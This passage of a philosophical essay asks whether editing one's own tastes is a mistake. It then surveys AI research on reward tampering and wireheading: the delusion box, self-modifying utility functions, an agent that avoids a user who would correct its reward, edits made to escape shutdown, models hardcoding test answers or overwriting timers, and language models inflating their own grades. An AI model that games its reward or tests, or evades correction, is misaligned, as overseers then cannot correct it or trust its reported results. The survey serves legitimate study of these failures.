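Whether the carpenter is mistaken when he calls table legs fascinating depends on what he means by the word. If he still uses it as he did when he was human, his claim is false. If it now expresses the standard that the exoself gave him, his claim is true, and he and Kate mean different things by it. The same goes for the aliens of *In Praise of Boredom*, who could know that their lives are "human::boring" and not care.

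Yudkowsky accepts that no argument would move every possible mind. In his view, moral arguments would not move a mind that wanted only paperclips, so he rejects the claim that badness gives every agent a reason to act. If someone objected that choosing the human standard is parochial, he would answer that we need some standard to decide whether being parochial is a fault, and ours is the only one we have.

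### Caring and importance

In *The Importance of What We Care About* (1982), Harry Frankfurt argues that caring about something makes it important to the person who cares. He later argued similarly that children are precious to their parents because their parents love them, and that this love doesn't usually come from having judged the children worthy. According to The New York Sun's *Contemplating the Philosophy of Love*, Frankfurt thinks the function of love is to make people's lives meaningful, not to make people good.

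This seems to excuse the carpenter completely, but Frankfurt discusses a man with an even more trivial concern, who cares a great deal about not stepping on the cracks in the pavement. Frankfurt says the man is right to think that the cracks are important to him, since his caring has made them so, but that he makes the error of caring about something that isn't worth caring about. It isn't worth caring about because it was not important to him to make the cracks important to himself.

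Peer may well pass this test. Frankfurt thought that people need something to care about to escape a deadening boredom, and Peer has an eternity to fill, so it is very important to him to make something important to himself. The test gives him no reason to prefer operas to table legs if both would hold his interest equally well.

Wolf objects that people ask what deserves their devotion, and Frankfurt leaves that question out. Frankfurt's account fits some of Wolf's own examples, such as visiting her brother in hospital or staying up all night to sew her daughter's Halloween costume. She doesn't have to check first whether her daughter is worth it. But people choosing an occupation often want to know whether it is worth the trouble. Wolf argues that if we want to keep talking about meaning and encouraging people to find it, we have to accept some objectivity about value. Otherwise we could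 only advise them to care about whatever they can.

Her reply explains what we assume when we give such advice, but the assumption might be false. To make sense, the advice requires only that a person can love something that doesn't deserve it, not that value is independent of all human beings, let alone of every possible mind.

### Coherent eccentrics

Parfit described a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this was plainly irrational. Street disagreed in a 2009 paper, "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference". She argued that if we imagine such people in enough detail, we find that their concerns are coherent and that they have no reason to give them up. She called them "ideally coherent eccentrics".

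Richard Chappell summarises and criticises Street's argument in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). In one version of the case, the man starts caring about the pain as soon as Tuesday arrives, so what he wants on Monday conflicts with what he wants on Tuesday. In the other, he stays indifferent throughout Tuesday. This second man, whom Street calls Indy, doesn't seem irrational. She imagines that every Tuesday he becomes as detached from pain as a monk walking on hot coals.

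Chappell replies that Indy isn't ignoring suffering, because he doesn't really suffer on Tuesdays. Suppose we test this by making Indy choose between moderate suffering on Wednesday and the full experience of intense suffering on Tuesday, which a machine will give him, if necessary by convincing him that it is Wednesday. If he chooses the milder suffering, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays, but if he chooses the intense suffering, he would look as irrational as Parfit said.

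The permanent carpenter is like Indy. The exoself has changed what it is like for him to turn a table leg, so his preference for the lathe reflects a real difference in his experience. A purer eccentric would find the work as tedious as we do and still insist on doing it for ever. Chappell's objection may show that something is wrong with that eccentric, but it doesn't apply to the carpenter, because he loves the work.

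Street's theory still allows people to be wrong about value. Her 2006 paper sketches a view on which a person has a reason to do something if he would still think so after making his judgements fit together and checking them against the facts. By this standard, someone who thinks he has a reason to treat outsiders worse may be wrong, and Peer's neglect of Kate may be a mistake. But a carpenter who has deleted every other concern has no other values that his love of table legs could conflict with.

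Street also considers an ideally coherent Caligula, who is much harder to excuse. According to a commenter on exapologist's *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home* (2013), part of her answer is to separate moral reasons from a person's reasons overall. Caligula's acts could then be immoral even if he had no reason, all things considered, to stop. Kate could use the same distinction to call the carpenter's edit discreditable while admitting that he has no reason to care.

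### The debunking argument

Peer's retort to Kate suggests an argument against trusting her boredom at all. The main idea, that evolution set what interests us, appears in Bostrom's 1997 post. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad describe arguments of this kind as attempts to show that natural selection shaped some of our values in a way that makes them epistemically defective. Applied to boredom, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

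- Natural selection shaped what bores human beings.
- It did so because boredom was useful, and would have done so whether or not anything was boring in itself.
- If we would have made a judgement whether or not it was true, our making it is no evidence that it is true.
- So our boredom with table legs is no evidence that they are boring in themselves.

Street's Darwinian dilemma is the most developed general version. If natural selection is unrelated to independent truths about value, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if the values it gave us matched those truths. We can't rely on reflection to correct them, because when we reflect we test some of our values against others, and selection shaped them all. If there is a relation, it is presumably that our ancestors survived because they could detect the truth about value. Street thinks this is bad science, because a simpler explanation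 is that certain judgements led our ancestors to act in ways that left more descendants, whether or not the judgements were true.

Some philosophers defend the idea that evolution tracked the truth. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to it fail. Tracking is plausible for part of what boredom does. If boredom was useful because it moved people on when they had stopped learning, it had to respond to whether they were learning. We may therefore have some reason to trust it as a sign that there is nothing more to learn from an object. But this doesn't show that it is bad to stay with the object anyway, as premise 3 requires. An animal could benefit from moving on even if there were no truth about whether staying is bad.

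Another reply is less useful to Kate than it first seems. In *Darwin and moral realism*, Skarsaune (2011) argues that realists can accept one side of the dilemma if, roughly, pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, and the other side if not. In the first case, if evolution led us both to enjoy certain things and to think them good, many of those judgements will be correct because the enjoyment is good. But this defence relies on the value of pleasure, and the carpenter has plenty of pleasure.

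Critics also say the argument proves too much. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes the common response that if evolution undermines objective reasons for action, it must also undermine objective reasons for belief. We would then have no objective reason to believe in evolution. Street says in a note that she thinks her argument extends to reasons for belief, so she wouldn't regard this as a refutation.

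The argument may also undermine the objective value of pleasure, which matters more for the dispute over Peer. Street imagines a patient with a broken leg who takes a drug that makes him enjoy the sensation he used to hate. If the sensation is still pain, it is hard to believe that it is still bad for him in itself. If it stopped being pain when he stopped minding it, then the badness of pain depends on his minding it. She thinks a similar argument applies to pleasure. So a hedonist can't easily dismiss Kate's boredom as a product of evolution while still treating the carpenter's joy as good regardless of anyone's attitudes.

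Some realists would answer that value is objective if it doesn't depend on people's beliefs about value, even if it does depend on felt likes and dislikes. Pleasure could be objectively good in that sense. But this reply again helps the carpenter's case more than Kate's, since he likes what he is doing.

The origin of Peer's passion can also count against him. Street says that any good causal explanation of our values raises the dilemma, not just a Darwinian one. We know that the exoself caused Peer's passion for carpentry, whether or not table legs merited it. If he claims that table legs really merit his devotion, he has even less reason to trust his feelings than Kate has to trust hers. He can avoid the problem by saying only that he enjoys himself.

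The argument does little to weaken Wiggins's or Yudkowsky's position. Both tie the standard to human beings, so they expect it to have a human history. Yudkowsky remarks that love had to arise from something that wasn't love, and the same could be true of a taste for novelty.

### A mind that we would bore

Debunking starts from where our standard came from. The symmetry argument starts from the existence of other possible standards.

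- There could be a mind that is much more easily bored than we are.
- It would judge our lives as we judge Peer's.
- Our standard is no more authoritative than its standard.
- So if its verdict doesn't show that our lives are bad, our verdict doesn't show that Peer's is.

Such a mind might say that ordinary human lives are repetitive too. Someone who lives to eighty eats about 29,000 breakfasts, most of them much alike, tells her friends the same stories, and reads hundreds of novels in which people misunderstand each other and then marry. She might protest that every friend and every novel is different, but the carpenter also says that every plank is different.

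One reply uses the learning standard, which ties interest to what a particular mind has left to learn. By that standard, the restless mind is right to be bored with a novel if it sees everything in it at a glance, but a human reader, who can learn from the novel for weeks, is right to stay interested. The carpenter's fascination with table legs fails the standard because he has nothing left to learn from them. This is a good answer for novels and friendships, though not for the breakfasts. It also assumes that the restless mind ought to care about learning as we do, and it may want change for its own sake.

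Yudkowsky can accept the symmetry and deny that it matters. He thinks that we, in turn, would find such aliens' civilisation needlessly chaotic and complain that they never played a game long enough to get good at it. He thinks two species with similar kinds of boredom might find each other's worlds worth visiting. If their kinds of boredom aren't similar, each can correctly call the other's lives boring by its own definition. When Kate calls Peer's life boring, she uses the human definition, and the existence of another one doesn't make her wrong. But she can't then claim that anything beyond human standards supports her judgement.

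A realist could instead concede to the restless mind that our lives may be poorer than some possible lives, just as most people think a chimpanzee's life is poorer than ours. It wouldn't follow that our lives are bad. We also can't be blamed for not living in a way that is beyond us, whereas the permanent carpenter could have gone on writing operas and chose to destroy his interest in them. On this reply, the symmetry argument weakens the claim that his life is objectively bad but leaves the charge of discredit largely intact.

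### What each position can say about the carpenter

| Position | Verdict on the permanent carpenter | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Realism about interest | Mistaken | Table legs don't merit his fascination, whatever anyone feels |
| Nagel's realism, if carpentry is optional | Merely different | His interest is what gives the work its value |
| McDowell and Wiggins | Mistaken, if the edit damaged his sensibility | A better judge would see that the work merits less |
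| Yudkowsky | Worse off by our standards | He is mistaken only if he still means what we mean by "fascinating" |
| Frankfurt | Merely different | He needed something to care about, and this holds him |
| Wolf | Worse off in one respect | His life lacks meaning, however happy he is |
| Street | Merely different, though Kate may deplore him | His concerns are coherent, so he has no reason to give them up |

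## Artificial agents that can edit their own reward

Engineers have a practical reason to ask what an agent would do with something like Peer's exoself. In reinforcement learning, designers tie a numerical reward to some task, and training makes a program more likely to repeat whatever led to a high reward. But the program runs on a physical machine, and a capable program might find a way to change the number, or the code that calculates it, without doing the task.

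Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, compares such a program to a hedonistic act utilitarian, because both choose the action they expect to produce the most of a single good. The comparison is loose, since a utilitarian counts everyone's pleasure, whereas the program counts only its own reward, which may not involve any feeling. Roff also notes that the usual theory treats the agent and its environment as separate, like a ball and a billiard table, so the agent has no way to change its goal. Research on tampering starts by dropping the assumption that they are separate.

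### Three ways to get reward without doing the task

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for each gem it puts in a box. A camera films the box, and a piece of code called the reward function computes the reward from the camera's images. The robot could tamper with the signal by holding a photograph of a gem in front of the camera. It could edit the reward function to always return 1. Or it could leave the camera and code alone and exploit the badly specified task by repeatedly taking the same gem out of the box and putting it back.

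*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses "reward tampering" to mean interfering with the camera or the code, but not gaming the reward function by reusing a gem. The term also covers interfering with the feedback that trains a reward function. For example, an agent that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer might design its own update to keep its reward at the maximum.

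Niven's wirehead tampers with a signal, while Peer edits the function that decides what delights him.

Tasks can be badly specified because reward functions often mix people's final goals with the means to them, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. Someone who wants a clean house might reward a robot for every bag of rubbish it fills. This works while the robot behaves like an ordinary cleaner, but the robot could earn more by making rubbish. In *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw (2025) proposes that a system hacks its reward when pursuing a proxy makes it do worse at the true objective outside some range of behaviour. His remedy is to keep the system close to a reference behaviour.

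It isn't always obvious which of these has happened. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models* (Africa and Ting, 2026) describes a robotic gripper that learned to place itself between a camera and an object so that it seemed to have grasped the object. The paper classes this as exploiting a loophole, but the gripper also blocked the camera's view, which looks a lot like holding a photograph up to it.

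### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), gave one of the first formal accounts of agents that can tamper with their own input signals. In their model, all of an agent's observations pass through a "delusion box", which the agent can program to alter them. The agents are idealised learners with unlimited computing power. They start with every environment that a computer could simulate and rule out those that don't match what they have observed.

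An agent that seeks reward programs the box to report the maximum reward, 1, at every step. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and *r* the average reward it expects if the box exists but goes unused. Using the box is worth at least *p* per step. Not using it is worth at most *pr* + (1 − *p*), because no reward can exceed 1. The box is therefore the better choice once *p* is greater than 1/(2 − *r*). An agent that expects an average reward of 0.8 without using the box will use it by the time it is about 83 per cent sure the box exists, and one that expects 0.5 will use it by about 67 per cent.

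Ring and Orseau argue that two other kinds of agent would also use the box. An agent that wants to observe some goal being reached would make the box display the goal, and an agent that wants to predict its observations correctly would make it display something predictable. Both would then stop seeing the real world. The reward-seeking agent can replace only its reward and leave its other observations unchanged. Ring and Orseau remark that it therefore keeps its ability to reason, unlike a human drug user.

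Only their knowledge-seeking agent avoids using the box constantly. It is designed to rule out as many possible environments as it can, and it learns nothing about the world beyond the box from output that it programmed itself.

Ring and Orseau then allow the environment to overwrite the agent's code. An agent that gets full reward from the box has nothing more to gain, but it would lose all of that reward if the environment overwrote the code that operates the box. Under certain conditions, its best strategy is therefore the same as that of an agent that aims only to survive. Ring and Orseau present most of these results as statements with supporting arguments, not as theorems.

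### Scoring the edit before making it

An agent with a delusion box changes what it sees but keeps its goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents that can change their goal. The goal is represented by a utility function, which scores histories by how much the agent values them. At each step, the agent chooses both an action in the world and its next utility function.

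Let *u*ₜ be the agent's utility function at the present step *t*. Let *h*ₖ be the history up to step *k* if the agent keeps choosing actions as it does now, and let *h*\*ₖ be the history up to that step if the edit changes how it chooses. E is the expected value, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. Each sum covers every step *k* from *t* onwards. The three kinds of agent score an action as follows.

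| Agent | Score | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ *u*ₖ₊₁(*h*ₖ)] | Scores each future step by the utility function it will have by then |
| Ignorant | E[Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ *u*ₜ(*h*ₖ)] | Uses its present utility function, but doesn't foresee that an edit will change its behaviour |
| Realistic | E[Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ *u*ₜ(*h*\*ₖ)] | Uses its present utility function and foresees the change in its behaviour |

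Suppose the gem robot has ten steps left, expects to collect 0.8 gems per step, and doesn't discount the future. It can replace its utility function with one that gives 1 whatever happens. It would then have no reason to collect anything, so suppose it would stop.

| Agent | Score without the edit | Score with the edit | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | Makes the edit |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Has no preference, so may make the edit by accident |
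| Realistic | 8 | 0 | Declines |

The hedonistic robot scores the edit at 10 because its new function will award 1 at each of the ten steps. The ignorant robot wrongly predicts that it will keep collecting gems after the edit, so it scores editing and not editing the same. If it happens to make the edit, it ends up with no gems. The realistic robot predicts that it will stop collecting gems after the edit, and because it still scores that future by gems, it gives the edit 0.

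Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that types its moves into a text interface and discovers a bug that lets it give itself maximum utility forever by typing a command. A hedonistic program uses the command, and then only has to prevent anyone from restoring its old utility function. A realistic program predicts that it would play worse chess afterwards, so it doesn't use the command.

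They prove that if a realistic agent starts out choosing the best actions by its original utility function, every later version of it will also choose the best actions by that original function. The agent may still rewrite itself in harmless ways, such as to run faster. But the proof covers only changes to the utility function. A realistic chess program might still alter the software that reports who won, because its utility depends on those reports.

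One proposed remedy is a *model-based utility function*, which has the agent value the world as its own model represents it instead of the signals it receives. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* discusses this approach. A gem robot built this way would gain nothing by holding up a photograph, because its model would still contain an empty box. The approach requires an accurate model, but an agent without one has simpler problems than wireheading, since it may harm itself by mistaking one object for another.

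### Guarding a trivial goal

The realistic robot declines the edit because it wants gems and the edit would leave it without any. It doesn't need to believe that constant, effortless satisfaction is bad. A permanent carpenter who reasoned the same way would refuse to have his love of opera restored, because he would make fewer table legs if he spent his days writing operas.

So the theorem doesn't support premise 2, that table legs don't merit endless interest, or premise 6, that the faults in the carpenter's life are objectively bad. It fits Peer's retort to Kate better, since a realistic agent with her tastes and one with his would each refuse to become like the other. The theorem shows only what agents built on the realistic rule would do, so it doesn't settle how a person should choose for a changed self.

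The 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues includes an example in which the guarded goal is plainly a mistake. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid, and gets reward according to what is in the goal area:

reward = *d* × (number of diamonds) + *r* × (number of rocks)

The designers want *d* to be +1 and *r* to be −1, so that the agent collects diamonds. By mistake, the agent starts with a function that rewards rocks instead. A user standing in the grid will correct the function if the agent passes by, but the agent can also change *d* and *r* itself by stepping on certain tiles.

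An ordinary reward-maximising agent sets both numbers to +1 and collects everything. An agent that judges the future by its current reward function, and foresees the effects of changing that function, avoids the tiles. The same foresight leads it to avoid the user, who could correct the function, so it collects rocks.

The designers could instead have the agent plan as though its present function will choose all its later actions. It then has no reason to avoid the user. The user corrects it as it passes, and it collects diamonds. This approach deliberately uses something like the ignorant agent's blindness, but such an agent also has no reason to protect its function from accidents.

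Another solution is to give the agent the goal of satisfying what the user really wants, and to have it treat the user's corrections as evidence of what that is. If it trusts the user, it will visit them for correction as soon as it can. But it might pursue this evidence too aggressively and forcibly interrogate people about their preferences.

Of these agents, the last is the most like a person who accepts premise 1. She thinks her fascination with something can be mistaken, so she treats it as evidence of what merits interest. For her, using the exoself would be like bending the needle of a pressure gauge, which changes the reading but not the pressure. The agent differs from her in that its standard is only what its user wants, so it would fill a warehouse with table legs if its user loved them.

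### When changing one's goal pays

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any intelligent agent would try to preserve its goals, but he allowed some exceptions. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) reports these as cases where an agent cares directly about the form of its utility function, needs the storage space the function uses, or changes the function to influence others. For example, an agent may deter an attack by visibly giving itself a desire for revenge, even if taking revenge would harm it.

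Miller and colleagues develop the last of these. Suppose an agent promises to reward Alice if she treats it well. Once she has done so, it has nothing to gain by rewarding her, and if she foresees this, she won't cooperate. The agent can solve the problem by giving itself a strong dislike of breaking promises, if Alice can see that it has done so. An agent has reason to make such an edit when it expects to do better by its old function, cares how others treat it, and has a function that others can at least partly observe.

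For example, suppose the gem robot's owners will switch it off after two steps unless it edits itself to care about their wishes. It can expect 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 gems if it refuses, and 10 × 0.4 = 4 gems if it makes the edit and then spends half its time on their wishes. A realistic robot that wants only gems will therefore make the edit and give itself another goal.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the agent's edits don't themselves affect what happens in the world. The owners' reaction breaks that assumption. Everitt and colleagues (2021) make the condition explicit by requiring the reward function to be "private", meaning it can't directly affect the rest of the world. They mention that without privacy, an agent might change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate.

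Even in these cases, the agent uses its present goal to decide whether to make the edit. So the exceptions don't justify editing oneself only to enjoy the result, unless enjoyment was already the goal. It may well have been Peer's goal, since he has long wanted to be absorbed in something for ever. Given that goal, the exoself is a sensible tool, and a realistic agent in his place would use it too.

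Miller and colleagues interpret wireheading in machines similarly. If an agent we designed to promote some goal tampers with the meter that measures its progress, they conclude that we were mistaken about the agent's goal. Its goal was a high reading, and promoting our goal was only its first way of getting one. On this interpretation, the hedonistic robot makes no mistake by its own standards either. A critic of Peer or the robot has to bring in an outside standard, as the engineers do when they complain that nobody is collecting the gems.

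### Whether trained agents want reward

The agents in these proofs maximise reward or utility by definition, but a neural network trained with rewards may not. Alex Turner, an AI researcher who writes as TurnTrout, argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that such training usually won't produce an agent whose main goal is reward.

Turner argues that reward during training strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's computations are then about rubbish, so the reward strengthens its tendency to deal with rubbish. If the robot later learns how the button works, it still has no particular desire to press it. It can also foresee that pressing the button would make it want to press buttons, and the rubbish would then stay on the floor. This is how the realistic agent reasons, and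 he thinks it is also why most people don't wirehead.

Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that this doesn't mean they will aim for reward. Evolution selected our ancestors for spreading their genes, yet people don't mainly aim to do that. Selecting for reward also selects just as strongly for whatever reliably goes with it, such as putting rubbish in bins.

He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing its task to completing the task without reward. He applies this test to people and admits that most of us would probably choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. So even on his view, some of our wants are for the reward, though he expects these to be weaker than our other values.

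Turner's argument mainly concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network's behaviour directly without giving it a separate model of the world to plan with. He accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises reward by definition, would wirehead. He credits Steve Byrnes with noticing part of the mistake, since Byrnes had complained that even experts sometimes talk as if reinforcement-learning agents plan to maximise future reward.

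*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* explains how an agent's design matters. In a model-based design, programmers write a model of the world and a value function as separate parts of the code. In a model-free design, the network might not learn to plan, and if it does, its goal might not match the reward function.

An agent with a separate value function won't inevitably wirehead. If it has never tampered with its reward, it must judge its first attempt by the values it has already learned, which may concern rubbish or chess. If it tampers, the large reward will change those values so that it wants to tamper again. An agent that understands this can avoid tampering, much as a person can understand exactly how heroin works without wanting any.

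Others think Turner underestimates the problem. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, had earlier concluded that wireheading remained an unsolved problem for rational, self-improving machines above a certain level of ability. Reducing Suffering's *How likely is wireheading* tentatively suggests that it may be fairly uncommon. Animals that fake their own reward signals are less likely to pass on their genes, and developers would presumably discard a program that stopped working because it faked its own, though only if they noticed.

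In a later essay, Turner considers direct reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. He had argued that an agent wouldn't know about reward early enough in training for the thought of it to become a basic motive. But language models encounter text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about it from the start. Some of that text claims that clever AIs always chase reward, and the models might come to behave that way. He also thinks it would be easy to make a language model prioritise reward on purpose, perhaps just by telling it to.

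He nonetheless thinks that nearly all the cheating observed so far exploits badly specified tasks. For example, a model may write the expected test answers into its code instead of writing a program that works. He contrasts this with *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an Anthropic experiment in which researchers tried to lead the language model Claude in stages towards changing its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

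Readers of *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target* questioned whether this distinction is clean. One described an AI that had to make a function run faster and instead overwrote the timer so that it showed zero seconds. This exploits the wording of the task, but it also alters the measuring device. Another reader suggested asking where the agent intervenes in the causal chain from its work to its reward. That seems a better question, because we can describe what the system did before we decide what its goal was. When a model writes "I should do this to get a higher reward", the words may only mean that it should do well.

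### Language models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting tested what happens when a language model controls its own reward. They first prove that if an action always gives the maximum reward of 1, and honest work gives at most *r*, which is less than 1, then that action beats a step of honest work by at least 1 − *r*. For the gem robot, *r* is 0.8, so the advantage is 0.2 per step, or 2 over ten steps, the same amount the hedonistic robot gained from its edit.

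They then trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and writing one-sentence summaries of news articles. An automatic measure scored the summaries by comparing them with reference summaries. Africa and Ting trained the models with REINFORCE, one of the policy-gradient methods that Turner's argument covers. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. They compared three arrangements.

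| Condition | Does the model grade its answer? | What sets its reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | The external score |
| Honest | Yes | The external score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

When Llama's own grades set its reward for summaries, it gave itself nearly full marks, about 0.95, while its accuracy stayed around 0.05. In the control condition, where it had no control over its marks, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20.

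Models can grade themselves generously even when they get no reward for it, so the honest condition, in which grades don't affect reward, serves as a baseline. For summaries, the average grade exceeded the average accuracy by about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and by about 0.55 when it didn't, so we can attribute about 0.37 of the inflation to the reward. Inflation was much lower for film reviews, at about 0.20 when the grade set the reward. In the honest condition, there was almost no inflation for reviews or arithmetic, and the models sometimes graded themselves too low.

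Models that inflated their grades didn't always stop doing the work. When its rewards came from its own grades, Mistral got about 75 per cent of its arithmetic right, though it still overstated the grades. Africa and Ting suggest that a more capable model may treat doing the task and inflating the grade as two separate sources of reward.

This is wireheading in a thin sense, because the grade produced the reward and the models raised it without producing what it was supposed to measure. But the researchers had given the models control of the grade and made grading part of every round. The models didn't have to find a way into the reward mechanism, and they didn't change the reward function, which always returned whatever grade they wrote. They also never had to choose between reward without a good summary and a good summary without reward, so they never faced Turner's test. His account predicts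 the same result, since training that rewards high grades will strengthen the habit of giving them whether or not the model wants anything.

The models are also small, and Africa and Ting warn that larger ones might not inflate their grades, or might do so more subtly. A model that understood its situation might inflate its grades even when they didn't affect its reward, because people could use them to decide whether to deploy it. None of this resembles Peer's change of passion.

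### A taste for novelty

The engineers hope that a boredom-like motive would draw an agent away from anything that had stopped teaching it something. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent shows how this could help, since it avoids the delusion box while the other agents keep using it. They conclude that such an agent may be the best candidate for a general artificial intelligence. But it avoids the box because it seeks knowledge about the world, and it would be no more inclined to collect our gems than anything else. A cruder agent, rewarded for raw surprise, could spend its time in front of the noisy television.

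Designers could instead add a bonus for novelty to the reward for the task. Suppose the gem robot earns an extra 0.1 per step for seeing new things. Its score without the edit rises from 8 to 9, which is still less than the 10 it gets by fixing its utility at 1. A larger bonus can't reverse the result, because 1 is the maximum utility per step. The hedonistic robot won't find constant utility dull, because the edit removes the part of its utility function that would have penalized dullness, and the permanent carpenter avoids boredom in the same way.

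The taste for novelty might also be a rule outside the utility function, such as an instruction to try something at random now and then. A hedonistic agent would still make the edit. A realistic agent might delete the rule because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, exploring usually lowers its expected utility.

If novelty is one of the things a realistic agent values, the agent will see losing it as bad and so have a reason to refuse the edit. An agent fond of table legs would have just as much reason to refuse an edit that removed that fondness.
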